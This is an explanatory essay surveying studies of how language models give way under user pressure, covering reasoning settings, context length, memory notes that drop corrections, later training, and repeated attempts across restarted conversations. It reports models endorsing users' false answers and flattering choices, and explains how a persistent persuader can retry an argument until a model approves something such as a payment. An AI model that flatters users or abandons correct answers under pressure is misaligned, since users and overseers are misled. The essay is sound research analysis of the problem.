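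The amount of computation behind an answer varies because many current models can write out reasoning before they reply. Each word of reasoning passes through all the model's layers, and later words can draw on it. Developers and users can often switch reasoning off or set how much the model does, and training affects how much it writes within those settings. In the elaboration likelihood model's terms, reasoning increases ability. Motivation has no obvious counterpart, but an instruction to check every claim, or training that rewards checking, may have some of the same effects.

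A model can run out of room to reason. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026) allowed Claude Sonnet 5 up to 64,000 tokens, or pieces of text, for each reply at its maximum reasoning setting. On 14 problems, mostly the largest puzzles and systems of equations, some replies went over the limit. The next reply started with a full allowance, so this only looks like exhaustion.

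Researchers could test a model for fatigue using the design of the depletion experiments. They would give the model a long, demanding task on an unrelated subject and then argue with it. If it yielded more than usual, they could delete the first task from the context and repeat the argument. The model would return to its usual behaviour at once, which would show that the earlier text, rather than the work of producing it, had caused the change.

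### Reasoning on and off

In *Reasoning or Rambling?*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether reasoning helps a model resist persuasion. They had seven models argue in pairs. Three of the models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3-32B and Hunyuan-7B, could run with reasoning on or off, so the researchers could compare each one with itself. For factual questions, they used only cases in which the listening model had first answered correctly and the other model argued for a wrong answer.

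The three models adopted the wrong answer less often with reasoning on. The average drop was 3.4 percentage points when the persuader sent only its argument, and 10.4 points when it also sent the reasoning it had written beforehand. Sending the persuader's reasoning had raised the persuasion rate by about 21 points on average, so the models' own reasoning helped more against the more effective attack.

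Zhao and colleagues then replaced the persuader's reasoning with other material to find out why it was so persuasive.

| What accompanied the argument | Wrong answers adopted |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.3% |
| The persuader's own reasoning | 65.8% |
| Meaningless padding of the same length | 62.3% |
| Random tokens of the same length | 61.6% |
| The conclusion, repeated to the same length | 70.9% |
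| Another model's reasoning on the same question | 32.4% |

Meaningless padding worked almost as well as reasoning, and repeating the conclusion worked better. Under the elaboration likelihood model, this would count as reliance on a cue, as when an uninvolved person counts the arguments without weighing them. But the content also matters. In the last row, reasoning borrowed from another model, which might not have fitted the argument, was less persuasive than no reasoning.

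Yang and colleagues give a more detailed account of when reasoning helps. They asked a model a question, and then a scripted user insisted on a particular answer for three turns. On questions with a known answer, the user's answer was always wrong. Some questions were logic puzzles that gave clues about a row of houses and their occupants. For these puzzles, the researchers computed the exact minimum number of clues needed to rule out the user's claim, and used it to measure how hard the claim was to check.

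Yang and colleagues pressed eight current models, with reasoning off, to accept false answers to puzzles. In one small puzzle, a clue gives the Swede's colour as white, so that clue alone refutes a user who insists on red. Rejecting the claim that the Dane owns the dog requires combining four clues. Excluding cases where a model endorsed the user's answer before any pressure, the models ended the conversation endorsing it 6.4% of the time when one clue refuted it and 48.0% of the time when refuting it took 12 or 16 clues.

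They also separated puzzles that a model could reliably solve from those it could not. On the harder questions, models adopted the wrong answer in 3.5% of conversations about puzzles they could solve and 35.5% of those about puzzles they couldn't. Most of these concessions therefore came when the model had no reliable answer to defend. Without this separation, a high overall rate of yielding could suggest that pressure had worn down a position the model could support.

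Yang and colleagues reran two models with maximum reasoning, and neither adopted a wrong answer on any puzzle or system of equations. On the harder puzzle questions, the rate of adopting wrong answers fell from 19.2% to zero for Claude Sonnet 5 and from 12.5% to zero for GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude's improvement is smaller than this suggests, because some replies were missing, mainly from the largest problems. In conversations the researchers could observe under both settings, its rate fell by 7.8 percentage points.

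Reasoning had less consistent effects when questions had no correct answer. Some questions asked the model to choose between two reasonable options, such as a warm bath and a slow walk, and the user then pressed for one of them. With maximum reasoning, Claude Sonnet 5 endorsed the user's choice in 25.2% of conversations, down from 44.2%. GPT-5.6 Luna endorsed it in about 90% under both settings.

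Neither study tested whether reasoning makes a language model quicker to accept a sound correction. The elaboration likelihood model predicts that it would, since a person who thinks harder about a strong argument is more likely to agree with it.

### How a long context can weaken an instruction

A model that doesn't tire can still follow an instruction less closely as a conversation grows. One possible reason is attention, the step in each layer that combines information from different parts of the text. An attention head, one of many units that carry out this step in parallel, gives every earlier word a score and converts the scores into shares that add up to one:

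share of word j = exp(sⱼ) / [exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₙ)]

Suppose a conversation includes an early instruction for the model to change its answer only if the user offers evidence. For simplicity, the instruction counts as one word with a score of 3, and every other word has a score of 0. The instruction then has a weight of e³, or about 20.1, and each other word has a weight of 1. Among 100 other words, the instruction gets 20.1/120.1, or about 17% of the attention. Among 1,000, it gets 20.1/1,020.1, or about 2%.

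The instruction's score is the same in both cases, and its share falls only because there are more words. To keep a 17% share among 1,000 words, it would need a score of about 5.3. Adding a second copy of the instruction with the same score would raise their combined share to about 4%. Removing the extra words, as a restart does, would restore the original share immediately.

Real models are more complicated than this example, with many heads in many layers. Training can make some heads score instructions very highly however long the text is. A model's earlier replies can also carry an instruction forward. If it has already asked the user for evidence twice, those requests are in the context as examples of what to do. The arithmetic shows how an instruction could lose influence, but we can't use it to calculate how much influence an instruction loses in a particular model.

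Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, tested whether models move steadily further from their instructions. They had three open models play customers with set goals in simulated shopping and airline conversations. At each turn, they compared the model's probabilities for the next words with those of GPT-4.1, which was given the same goal and the conversation so far. They measured the difference with KL divergence, which is zero when the probabilities are identical.

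The divergence stayed within a fairly narrow band over about ten turns. Reminding the models of their goals at the fourth and seventh turns lowered it, by up to 30% in Llama 3.1 8B. In another task, models had to write formally despite increasingly insistent requests for a casual style. The divergence again fluctuated around a level specific to each model.

To estimate that level, Dongre and colleagues fitted the change from one turn to the next as a function of the current divergence D:

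change in D = a + bD

If b is negative, high values of the divergence D tend to fall, and the expected change is zero at D = −a/b. For Llama 3.1 8B, the estimated level was 20.4 without reminders and 17.6 with them. The paper interprets a negative b as a force that pulls the model back towards this level. But b would also be negative if the divergence varied randomly around a fixed average, since a lower value usually follows an unusually high one. The results show that drift did not keep growing over these few turns, but they don't establish that anything corrects it.

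This kind of drift also differs from persuasion, because nobody in the customer conversations was trying to talk the model out of its goal. Dongre and colleagues used GPT-4.1 as the standard, so their measure would miss any drift that both models shared.

### When models give way

Yang and colleagues recorded when each concession first appeared. With reasoning off, their eight models ended 2,453 of 18,631 conversations by endorsing the answer the user had pushed. The table's last column uses these totals to give an approximate rate of yielding at each push, among conversations in which the model had not yet yielded. It excludes concessions the model later withdrew.

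| Push | Share of final adoptions that began here | Approximate rate among remaining conversations |
|---|---|---|
| First | 84.0% | 11.1% |
| Second | 9.3% | 1.4% |
| Third | 6.6% | 1.0% |

If refusing used up a limited capacity, the rate of giving in should rise with each push. Instead it fell sharply, even though the user's wording became more direct. The user first asked whether the model was sure, and by the third push was asking it to confirm the answer plainly.

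Personal choices account for much of this pattern. They made up more than half of the final adoptions, and for each model, at least 92% of the adoptions involving personal choices began at the first push. A model that had suggested a walk had little reason to resist a push for a bath. The published figures imply that roughly two-thirds of the other adoptions began at the first push and the rest later.

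The wording of the pressure mattered less than its timing. Every conversation contained the same three pushes. In 12 of the 13 versions, each push followed an extra sentence that either contained a fallacy, such as a claim that everyone agreed with the user, or expressed a feeling. Repetition alone led to adoption in 15.0% of conversations, compared with 12.9% for fallacies and 13.2% for emotional wording. Individual versions ranged from 9.1%, when the user said a model that disagreed didn't care about helping, to 17.4%, when the user claimed that everyone agreed.

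### Early yielding and hidden erosion

The falling rate does not rule out that repeated pushes wear the model down, because the conversations that remain after the first push are the ones in which the model was firmest. An invented example shows how this can hide a real effect. Suppose that in 100 of 1,000 conversations the model is wavering and has a 90% chance of yielding at each push. In the other 900 it is firm and has a 0.25% chance of yielding at the first push, but that chance doubles with each further push.

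The first push would produce about 92 concessions, the second 13 and the third 10. About 80% of concessions would come at the first push, close to what Yang and colleagues observed, even though every firm case weakened steadily. The number of concessions per push would also fall if repeated pushes had no cumulative effect, because the wavering cases would drop out.

A better test would compare similar conversations of equal length that end with the same push. In some, the user would already have pushed twice, while in others the user would have asked neutral questions instead. If the model yielded more after repeated pushes, the effect would be cumulative. The dilution of early instructions couldn't explain the difference, since the length would be the same.

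Withdrawn concessions are also hard to reconcile with a simple account in which pressure wears down resistance. On the harder puzzle questions, GPT-5.6 Luna endorsed the user's answer at some point in 59.8% of conversations but at the end in only 12.5%. We would not expect a person whose resistance had run out to recover while the pressure continued. However, across the eight models, only 23% of withdrawals on questions with a known answer brought back the correct answer. In the rest, the model gave a different wrong answer or none.

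A model can even become less agreeable late in a conversation. When the user's mood changed from joy to worry between the first and second pushes, Claude Sonnet 5's rate of endorsing personal choices fell from 85% to 30%. When the user sounded hopeless throughout, the rate at the second push was 72%. The groups were small, with at most 24 conversations each, but the results suggest that the model responded more to what the user had just said than to the total pressure.

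Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, looked for erosion before a model changes its answer. They gave six older or smaller models up to four persuasive messages arguing against their answers to yes-or-no questions. After each message, they asked the question again but kept this check out of the conversation, so that the model's reply to it could not influence later turns.

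In Llama 3.2-3B, the smallest model, 82.5% of the answer changes came at the first message. Huang and colleagues also report an average turn of change of 1.1 to 1.4 for Llama 3.2-3B and 3.2 to 5.3 for GPT-4o mini, depending on the type of question. A high average mainly reflects how often the model never changed its answer, rather than how slowly it changed, because there were only four persuasive messages and answers that never changed were counted as turn 6.

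In a second version, the models also rated their confidence from 0 to 5. Where an answer eventually changed, confidence started at an average of 4.2 and fell over successive turns before the change. This is the most direct sign of gradual weakening in these studies, because it appears before the answer changes. But it is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers grouped conversations by when the answer changed, and a change of answer almost implies that confidence fell just before it.

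Asking models to state their confidence also changed their resistance to persuasion, which the researchers were trying to measure. Models held out less often in 12 of the 18 combinations of model and question type, whereas in people, repeatedly expressing an attitude tends to strengthen it. But Llama 3.2-3B and Mistral 7B, which had been among the easiest to persuade, generally became harder to persuade, so the effect depends on the model.

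### Positions and actions over ten rounds

Besides the debates described earlier, Geng and colleagues examined what happens as a conversation lengthens and when a model only reads. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the model changed its stated position or its choice of a tool that implied a stance.

| | GPT-5, stated | GPT-5, tool choice | Claude Sonnet 4, stated | Claude Sonnet 4, tool choice |
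|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten rounds of persuasion with facts | 72.7 | 43.3 | 27.2 | 37.8 |
| Reading long texts | 13.5 | 10.1 | 18.4 | 17.8 |
| Researching a topic online | 1.7 | 9.9 | 10.6 | 14.9 |

The persuasion row covers moral and safety questions, while the other two cover politics, so differences between the rows may come from the topic as well as the activity.

Geng and colleagues varied the length of the persuasion from two to ten rounds. Stated positions shifted early and then levelled off, while shifts in tool choice grew substantially as the conversation continued. A study that only asked models for their opinions would have missed most of this cumulative effect. The result also differs from those of the human depletion studies, in which agreement increased but behaviour did not change.

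The growth in tool choices could be explained without anything like fatigue. A tool task comes with its own description and cues about what to do, and a few arguments may not outweigh them. Ten rounds add far more text in favour of the new view to the context. If this explanation is right, the same arguments pasted in as a single document should have much the same effect as the ten-round conversation.

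The reading experiment comes close to this, because it involved a lot of text and no pressure. The models read political works of up to 80,000 words and then answered survey questions on issues such as gun control. Grok 4's stated positions shifted most, in 27.2% of cases. Longer reading generally produced larger shifts with conservative works, while progressive works usually produced a shift early or not at all. Most models already leaned progressive, so they had less room to move in that direction.

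Geng and colleagues then hid the sentences most closely related to each survey question to test whether specific arguments had caused the shifts. Grok 4 had shifted in 90% of cases in a smaller test with conservative works, and it still shifted in 83 to 90% after they hid between 10 and 200 sentences. They conclude that the overall framing of the text matters more than particular passages. However, they selected sentences by similarity of meaning to the question, which could miss passages that support a view on gun control without mentioning guns.

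If a model changes its position after reading a book, depleted resistance doesn't explain the change, because nobody was pressing the model. Long contexts can therefore change a model's position without wearing down its resistance, and a researcher who found that a model yielded more after a long argument would first have to rule out this simpler effect.

### People, turn by turn

Most persuasion experiments measure people's views only before and after a message, so they can't show whether people give way at once or gradually. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) asked participants for their view after every message. Each participant discussed a claim, such as that social media are making people stupid, with GPT-5, which argued against the participant's initial view. Most of these conversations lasted four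 turns.

Moore and colleagues sorted the resulting paths into two groups. In one, 44 people barely moved, with an average final change of 0.039 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the other, 40 people changed by an average of 0.437. They moved substantially at first, then drifted partway back and settled, although GPT-5 was still arguing with them.

The method would have divided the participants into two groups even if their susceptibility had varied smoothly, so the results don't prove there are two kinds of people. Reporting a view after every message may also have made participants more committed to it. Still, the early movement resembles what Yang and colleagues found in models, and neither people nor models showed a steady decline under continued argument. Four turns within ten minutes are unlikely to tire anyone, so the data are weak evidence about the organiser's ten hours.

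The resemblance does not mean a model can stand in for a person. When Moore and colleagues prompted ordinary language models to play the participant, another model rated the conversations at 64.7 out of 100 for human likeness, compared with 80.0 for conversations with real people. A simulation that kept an explicit record of the participant's beliefs and updated it after each message scored 81.3.

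## Memory from one conversation to the next

Persuasion can last because people remember some of what happened. A union organiser who accepted a clause at midnight still knows the next morning what she agreed to, how she argued against it and whether the employer's figures were false. A language model starts its next conversation with none of this unless a product copies notes from earlier conversations into the context, as many assistants now do. In some experiments, models agreed with a user's mistaken view far more often when given such notes than when given a full transcript of the same conversation.

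### How persuasion lasts and fades in people

Kumkale and Albarracín (2004), in *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion*, combined 72 data sets from experiments that measured agreement at least twice after a persuasive message. On average, the later measurement came 18 days after the message. The table gives the change in agreement between the two measurements as d, so −0.21 means agreement fell by about a fifth of a standard deviation.

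| What people received | Change in agreement | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| A message with a reason to accept it, such as a credible source | −0.21 | −0.27 to −0.15 |
| A message alone | −0.11 | −0.21 to −0.02 |
| A message with a reason to doubt it | +0.08 | 0.03 to 0.13 |
| No message | +0.08 | −0.02 to 0.20 |

Persuasion by a credible source faded, but at the later measurement people who had received a message still agreed with it more than people who had not.

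Resistance can also fade. *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* describes an experiment in which participants read an inoculation message about climate science and then saw a misleading petition immediately, about 10 days later or about 30 days later. The researchers expected the protection to last 10 days but not 30, so they repeated the inoculation for some participants after 10 days. They conclude that boosters aimed at memory increase long-term resistance.

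People can also remember who misled them. If the organiser finds out that her employer invented a figure, she will probably check the next one he gives her, even if it is about pensions instead of strikes. This protects her only if she connects the new claim with the person who made it.

### The sleeper effect

People sometimes remember a message but no longer connect it with their reason for doubting it. The message may then persuade them more than it did at first, which psychologists call the sleeper effect. Hovland, Lumsdaine and Sheffield described it in 1949, after finding that an army propaganda film had changed US soldiers' opinions more nine weeks after they saw it than five days after.

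Hovland first suggested that people forget the untrustworthy source of a message. But in experiments he published with Weiss in 1951, participants could still remember the source at the later measurement. Hovland and Weiss concluded that people may remember both the message and its source but lose the connection between them. *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted* applies this idea to false news. If a reader sees a story with a "disputed" label and a friend later sends it without the label, the reader may no longer connect the story with the warning.

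The effect is hard to reproduce, as Pratkanis, Leippe and colleagues (1988) acknowledged in *In Search of Reliable Persuasion Effects* before reporting their own experiments. The averages in the table help explain why. Across all the studies, agreement with doubted messages rose by an average of 0.08, but it rose just as much among people who had received no message.

Kumkale and Albarracín found a larger rise in agreement, of about 0.25, when people learned the reason for doubt after the message and had been able and motivated to think about the arguments. When the reason for doubt came first, agreement hardly changed. In the 11 data sets that recorded whether participants remembered the reason for doubt, agreement rose more where fewer participants remembered it.

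The familiar version of the effect, in which people forget a discredited source, has the weakest support. Agreement rose by 0.02 when the reason for doubt was an untrustworthy source, compared with 0.22 when it was a statement that the message was wrong. Those statements always came after the message, which may explain part of the difference. When people learned about the untrustworthy source after the message, though, the rise was still only 0.09, with an interval that included zero.

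### What a restart removes

The sleeper effect requires someone to remember a message but forget the reason to doubt it. A language model that starts a new conversation without stored notes retains neither, so the effect can't occur.

Losing its memory between conversations protects a model that someone has persuaded. If a user talks a medical assistant into a wrong diagnosis on Monday, the mistake doesn't affect the answer another patient gets on Tuesday.

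The same loss of memory is a disadvantage when the model has resisted persuasion. If the assistant catches a user inventing a study on Monday, it has no record on Tuesday that would count against that user's next citation. Its training may cover the fact that people sometimes invent studies, but not that this person did. Inoculation in one conversation also gives no protection in the next, so someone whose trick failed can try it again on a model that has no record of the first attempt.

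### How assistants carry notes forward

*Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) describes three steps that memory systems share. The systems extract short pieces of text from a conversation, later retrieve those that seem relevant, and insert them into the new context. Mem0, a widely used system, has a language model write short plain-text notes. Zep stores memories as a graph of how items relate to one another, and MemOS adds details such as the period a memory applies to.

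The notes change the model's context but not its weights, and they can be very short. In one part of Bensal and colleagues' experiments, Mem0 supplied an average of 1.3 notes per question, or 47 tokens, in place of a conversation of up to eight turns.

A system can also maintain a single description of the user. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), researchers told a model to combine new information about a user's personality with the existing description and keep the result to 20 sentences. Each update can lose details, such as how the user came to hold an opinion or what the assistant said about it.

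Stored notes therefore don't give a model the organiser's kind of memory. They may bring back a user's claim without the model's objections to it.

### When a claim returns without its correction

Bensal and colleagues tested this with questions about science, medicine and morality. For each question, they had one language model play a user with a plausible misconception and another play the assistant. In the moral conversations, the user held a principle that could justify the wrong choice. A third model then answered the original question given either no earlier context, the full transcript, or notes from one of three memory systems.

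An answer counted as sycophantic if the model was right without any earlier context but switched to the user's wrong option when it received some. The table gives the rates for GPT-5.2.

| What the model received | Science and medicine | Moral questions |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier context | 1.3% | 1.0% |
| The full transcript | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Notes from Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |
| Notes from MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
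| Notes from Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |

The notes contained much less text than the transcript but changed far more moral answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed a similar contrast, with 1.6% for the transcript and 40.2% for Mem0's notes. The amount of text in favour of a view can't explain the difference. The effect on scientific and medical questions was much smaller, perhaps because the model had firmer answers to them.

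Bensal and colleagues mainly blame the extraction step, which can keep what the user said but drop the assistant's correction. They tested this by varying how the assistant had responded to the user's mistaken moral views. With Mem0, the rate was 43.7% when the assistant had been supportive and 42.1% when it had been critical, so its objections made almost no difference. With Zep, criticism lowered the rate from 24.8% to 15.7%, which suggests that Zep's notes preserved some of it. When the user had accepted the correction, Mem0's rate fell to 6.9%.

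The notes made models follow the user's view more closely, whether or not it was correct. When the user had been right, models that had first answered a moral question wrongly switched to the right answer in 72 to 87% of cases.

The moral results may partly reflect models misunderstanding what the user wanted. A model could take a note that the user puts loyalty before honesty as guidance on how to judge the question. In separate tests on moral questions, using notes instead of the transcript multiplied the rate of sycophancy by an average of 1.55, and changing the text that introduced the notes multiplied it by 1.31.

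*PersistBench* (2026) tries to avoid the misunderstanding by using questions that never call for an answer from the user's point of view. Its stored profiles contain a strong belief, a preference tied to the user's identity or a claim to expertise, any of which the model might echo without pressure. *OP-Bench* (2026) adds a test in which the user refers to a memory that the assistant never stored. An assistant that confirms the memory makes the same kind of error as the models that accepted the earlier answers Wang and Koch had invented.

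A profile might also increase agreement simply by making the conversation feel personal. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) proposes testing this by giving a model no profile, the user's own profile, or a very different person's profile. If the wrong profile raised agreement as much as the right one, the increase could not be due to accurate information about the user.

### Could notes cause a sleeper effect?

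Suppose the organiser tells an assistant that a leaflet from her employer claims strikes close one hospital ward in five, and that a court has found the leaflet misleading. The memory system stores only "Strikes close one hospital ward in five." A month later she asks whether hospital workers should be allowed to strike, and the model receives the claim without its source or the court's finding. The claim could then influence the answer more than it would have in the original conversation.

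*Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (2026) makes a similar comparison between the sleeper effect and AI agents that keep memories. The idea that notes cause this effect in models is still a hypothesis. Bensal and colleagues come close to testing it, since the assistant's correction resembles the statements that produced the larger effect in people. But their notes concerned the user's own views, so a model that agrees might be matching those views rather than agreeing because it has lost a reason for doubt.

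*Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026) examined how two memory systems handle facts that go out of date. In the test conversations, someone mentioned a colleague's role, which later changed. An assistant then used the stored note to decide what the colleague was allowed to do. When the conversation included the change, both systems updated the note, and the assistant made no wrong approvals in 16 requests. When the change happened outside the conversation, the old role stayed in the notes as a plain fact, and the assistant wrongly approved 69% of requests with one system and 75% with the other.

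Kwon also varied the wording of such a claim but not its content. Attributing the claim to a user made no or almost no difference in four of five models, while adding "probably" greatly reduced wrong approvals in all five. This matters for the hypothesis because a claim can't become more persuasive by losing a source the model would have ignored, though it could by losing an expression of doubt. However, Kwon did not include a source that the model had reason to distrust, and he used only a few constructed cases.

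A direct test would give the model a factual claim from a trusted source, the same claim from a discredited source, or no claim. The model would then answer a related question with either the full transcript or the extracted notes. If there were a sleeper effect, the model would agree with the claim from the discredited source more often with the notes than with the transcript, and this difference would be larger than when no claim was given. The user should express no opinion on the claim, so that the model could not agree merely to please them.

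### When the user's beliefs change

Notes about a user's opinions can go out of date, just as notes about a colleague's role can. *BeliefShift* (Myakala, Agrawal and Manche, 2026) tested how well models follow such changes, using 2,400 simulated histories of 10 to 50 conversations each, on health, politics, personal values and products. Human annotators rated the user's beliefs after each conversation on scales from −1 to 1, and each model had to estimate those ratings.

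Myakala and colleagues gave seven models either the current conversation alone or that conversation and the five most relevant earlier ones. When new evidence had changed the user's mind, they scored the estimate as

accuracy = 1 − (distance from estimate to new belief) / (distance from old belief to new belief)

A perfect estimate scores 1, and one that still matches the old belief scores 0. If a user's view of a treatment moves from 0.6 to −0.2 and the model estimates 0, the score is 1 − 0.2/0.8, or 0.75.

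The "evidence" column gives the share of conversations with new evidence in which the model clearly changed its estimate, minus the same share for conversations without new evidence. The "drift" score is meant to be high when a model avoids unsupported changes. Each cell gives the result for the current conversation alone, then the result with earlier conversations added.

| Model | Accuracy | Drift | Evidence |
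|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.71 → 0.83 | 0.63 → 0.61 | 0.38 → 0.42 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.68 → 0.74 | 0.79 → 0.81 | 0.51 → 0.63 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.66 → 0.79 | 0.71 → 0.74 | 0.44 → 0.58 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.61 → 0.70 | 0.67 → 0.69 | 0.31 → 0.39 |
| Mistral Large | 0.57 → 0.65 | 0.64 → 0.66 | 0.22 → 0.31 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.52 → 0.60 | 0.61 → 0.62 | 0.18 → 0.24 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.48 → 0.55 | 0.58 → 0.57 | 0.14 → 0.19 |

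Earlier conversations helped every model follow real changes of mind. Myakala and colleagues also report that models that follow such changes well are worse at avoiding drift. GPT-4o fits this pattern, but among the other six models, those that follow changes more accurately generally score better on avoiding drift too.

The drift score is also unreliable. It compares the directions in which the model's estimate and the user's belief moved, but it uses conversations in which the belief should not have moved. If the belief stayed exactly the same, the formula gives a perfect score whatever the model did.

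Myakala and colleagues conclude that models respond more to conversational pressure than to evidence, especially in politics. Their evidence scores contradict this, because all of them are positive, including those reported separately for politics. The estimates also can't show that models nudged users into new opinions, because the models were reading conversations that had already been written. The study measures how well 2024 models keep track of what someone else believes, which a model could do perfectly and still be easy to persuade.

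### Later training on conversations

An argument could also have a lasting effect if a developer used the conversation to train a later version of the model. The developer would select conversations it is permitted to use, decide which replies the model should learn from, and adjust the weights to make similar replies more likely. In simplified form, one step of training on N examples is

w_new = w_old + η × (g₁ + … + g_N) / N

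Here gᵢ is the change in the weights that would make the desired reply in example i more likely, and η sets the size of the step. A single conversation among a million usually has little influence, but thousands that shift the weights in the same direction can have a substantial effect.

What the model learns from a conversation also depends on which reply the developer trains it to give. Suppose a user talks a model out of a correct answer about vaccines. Training on the reply in which the model gave in makes similar concessions more likely. If the developer first replaces that reply with one that keeps the correct answer, training on the same conversation makes the model more likely to resist. The user's argument is the same in both cases, so its quality doesn't determine what the model learns.

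When the organiser changes her mind, only she changes, and she may remember who persuaded her and why. Changing a model's weights affects every conversation with the updated model, including those with people who never heard the argument, and can change its answers to other questions. The updated model may give the argument's conclusion but be unable to identify the conversations it came from. A developer can also restore the old weights, as OpenAI did when it withdrew its flattering version of GPT-4o.

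A researcher can test whether training has changed a model's position by asking the old and new versions the same question in conversations without stored notes. Different answers would show that the change is present from the start of a conversation, but not which training conversations caused it. To establish that, the developer would have to train another version without the suspected conversations and compare it with the new one.

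## Restarted conversations and many copies of one model

Suppose an employer's negotiator tries the same weak argument on a union organiser fifty times. By the fifth attempt, she knows the argument, has a reply ready and has stopped trusting him. A language model without stored notes meets the argument as new each time, while the negotiator remembers every attempt and can change his approach. A model that rarely gives way in a single conversation may therefore give way in at least one of fifty. How likely this is depends on whether the model has a small chance of giving way on every question or most of the risk is concentrated in a few.

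### At least one success in many attempts

Let p be the probability that an argument succeeds in one conversation. It fails with probability 1 − p, and it fails in all of n independent conversations with probability (1 − p)^n. The probability of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

If a model holds its position in 98% of conversations, the chance that it abandons that position at least once in 50 independent conversations is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%.

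The formula keeps p constant, which suits a persuader who repeats himself exactly. If he learns from his failures, p may rise with each attempt, so 64% could be too low. For the organiser, p should fall. If her chance of agreeing started at 0.02 and halved with each visit, the chance that she ever agreed would be about 4%, however often he came. But some people give in to persistence, and for them p would rise.

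The model's concession disappears when the conversation ends, so a single success is of little use to someone who hopes to change the model's view for good. It is more useful to someone who needs only one answer, such as approval for a payment.

### When some cases never succeed

The 64% figure also assumes that p is the same in every case. If attempts can never succeed in half the cases and succeed with p = 0.04 in the other half, the average is still 0.02. After fifty attempts, the chance of at least one success is then about 87% in the susceptible cases and zero in the rest, or about 43.5% overall. Even with unlimited attempts, the overall figure could not exceed 50%, whereas it would approach 100% if all cases were alike.

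The conversations about any one case are still independent. The mistake is to put the average p into the formula instead of averaging the results. Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026), in *More Bang for the Buck*, give the correct version for a model that makes repeated attempts at problems:

1 − E[(1 − p)^n]

E is the average over cases. If p differs between cases and there is more than one attempt, this is lower than the figure based on the average p.

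Each failure also makes it less likely that the case is susceptible. In the example, the negotiator starts with an even chance of facing a susceptible case. By Bayes' rule, that chance falls to about 11% after fifty failures, and his next attempt has less than a 0.5% chance of success, compared with 2% for his first. As Meir and colleagues explain, a problem that several attempts have failed to solve is more likely to be a hard one.

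*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) proves a related result, also for problem-solving. After many attempts, the average success rate depends mainly on how many cases have a near-zero chance of success on any one attempt. A single average rate of yielding doesn't show how many such cases there are.

### How much answers vary from run to run

The chance of a concession varies widely between cases. With reasoning off, the eight models that Yang and colleagues tested ended up endorsing the user's answer in 13.2% of conversations overall, but in 1.3% of those about easily checked facts and 77.0% of those about personal choices. Putting the overall rate into the formula gives a 94% chance of at least one concession in twenty conversations. The rate for easily checked facts gives 23%, and even that assumes that all the facts and models are equally susceptible.

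In some cases, p may really be zero for a given approach. Hu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Answers Are Contextually Persuadable*, repeated a claim many times within one prompt. Some answers changed almost at once, some changed after many repetitions, and some never changed. They explain that as the copies accumulate, the contribution they make through the model's attention settles to a fixed average, so the model's internal state approaches a limit. If the original answer still ranks first at that limit, more copies can't overturn it. The proof assumes an unlimited context window and applies only to exact repetition in a single prompt, so a different argument in a new conversation could still succeed.

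Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, compared models' run-to-run variation with their response to pressure. They asked 11 recent models about 240 short moral scenarios, 21 times each, then replayed one of the answers and added a single line of pushback. Across ten of the models, a user's opposing opinion had an effect about 40 percentage points larger when the model's 21 answers had been clearly divided than when all 21 had agreed. For Claude Sonnet 5, the effect was 91.7 points on the ten most divided scenarios and 25.5 points over the whole set. Claude Opus 5 showed no effect on either divided or unanimous scenarios.

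Pushback had an effect of 17.5 points even on unanimous answers in Claude Sonnet 5. Most scenarios produced unanimous answers, so these answers accounted for about half the total effect in the three models that this kind of pushback moved most.

Repeating whole conversations gives less clear evidence. Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion*, had one model play a user who discussed contested topics with 13 assistants for five turns. They ran 148 of these conversations twice with identical settings, and a judging model gave both runs the same verdict in 117 cases, or 79%. The model playing the user wrote new messages in each run, so it caused some of the variation.

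If there were only two possible verdicts, agreement of 79% could mean that every conversation had an 88% chance of ending in its usual one, or that 58% of conversations always ended the same way while the rest were equally likely to end either way. Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, helps to separate these possibilities. Its expected value is 0 if every case has the same chance of a given verdict, and it is 1 if each case gets the same verdict in every run. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) had eight models judge the persuasiveness of replies to online posts in three separate runs. Kappa was between 0.74 and 0.90 for seven of them and 0.44 for the eighth, MiniMax-M2.5. Most of the variation in the seven models' verdicts therefore came from differences between cases.

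A few runs still can't detect rare failures. In the worked example, two runs would agree about 96% of the time whether every case had a 2% chance of success or half had a 4% chance. Huang and Zhang note that 21 identical answers are compatible with a probability of up to 13% for the other answer. To be 95% confident that p is below 0.02 for one case, a researcher would need about 150 conversations without a failure.

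### One set of weights in many conversations

People who hear the same argument differ in what they know, whom they trust and how much they like to think things through. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that people who scored higher on a questionnaire about susceptibility to persuasion were somewhat easier to persuade. The clearest link was with a low need for cognition, meaning little enjoyment of effortful thinking. The link with the overall score was reliable in the pooled data but in only one of the three experiments.

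Conversations with one model share the same weights, so their failures can occur together. Suppose a misleading argument reaches 1,000 people, each of whom has an independent 2% chance of accepting it. About 20 will accept it, and rarely fewer than 10 or more than 30. Now suppose the same argument reaches 1,000 conversations with one model, and there is a 2% chance that training has left the model open to it, in which case the model accepts it every time. The expected number of acceptances is still 20, but the actual number is either 0 or 1,000.

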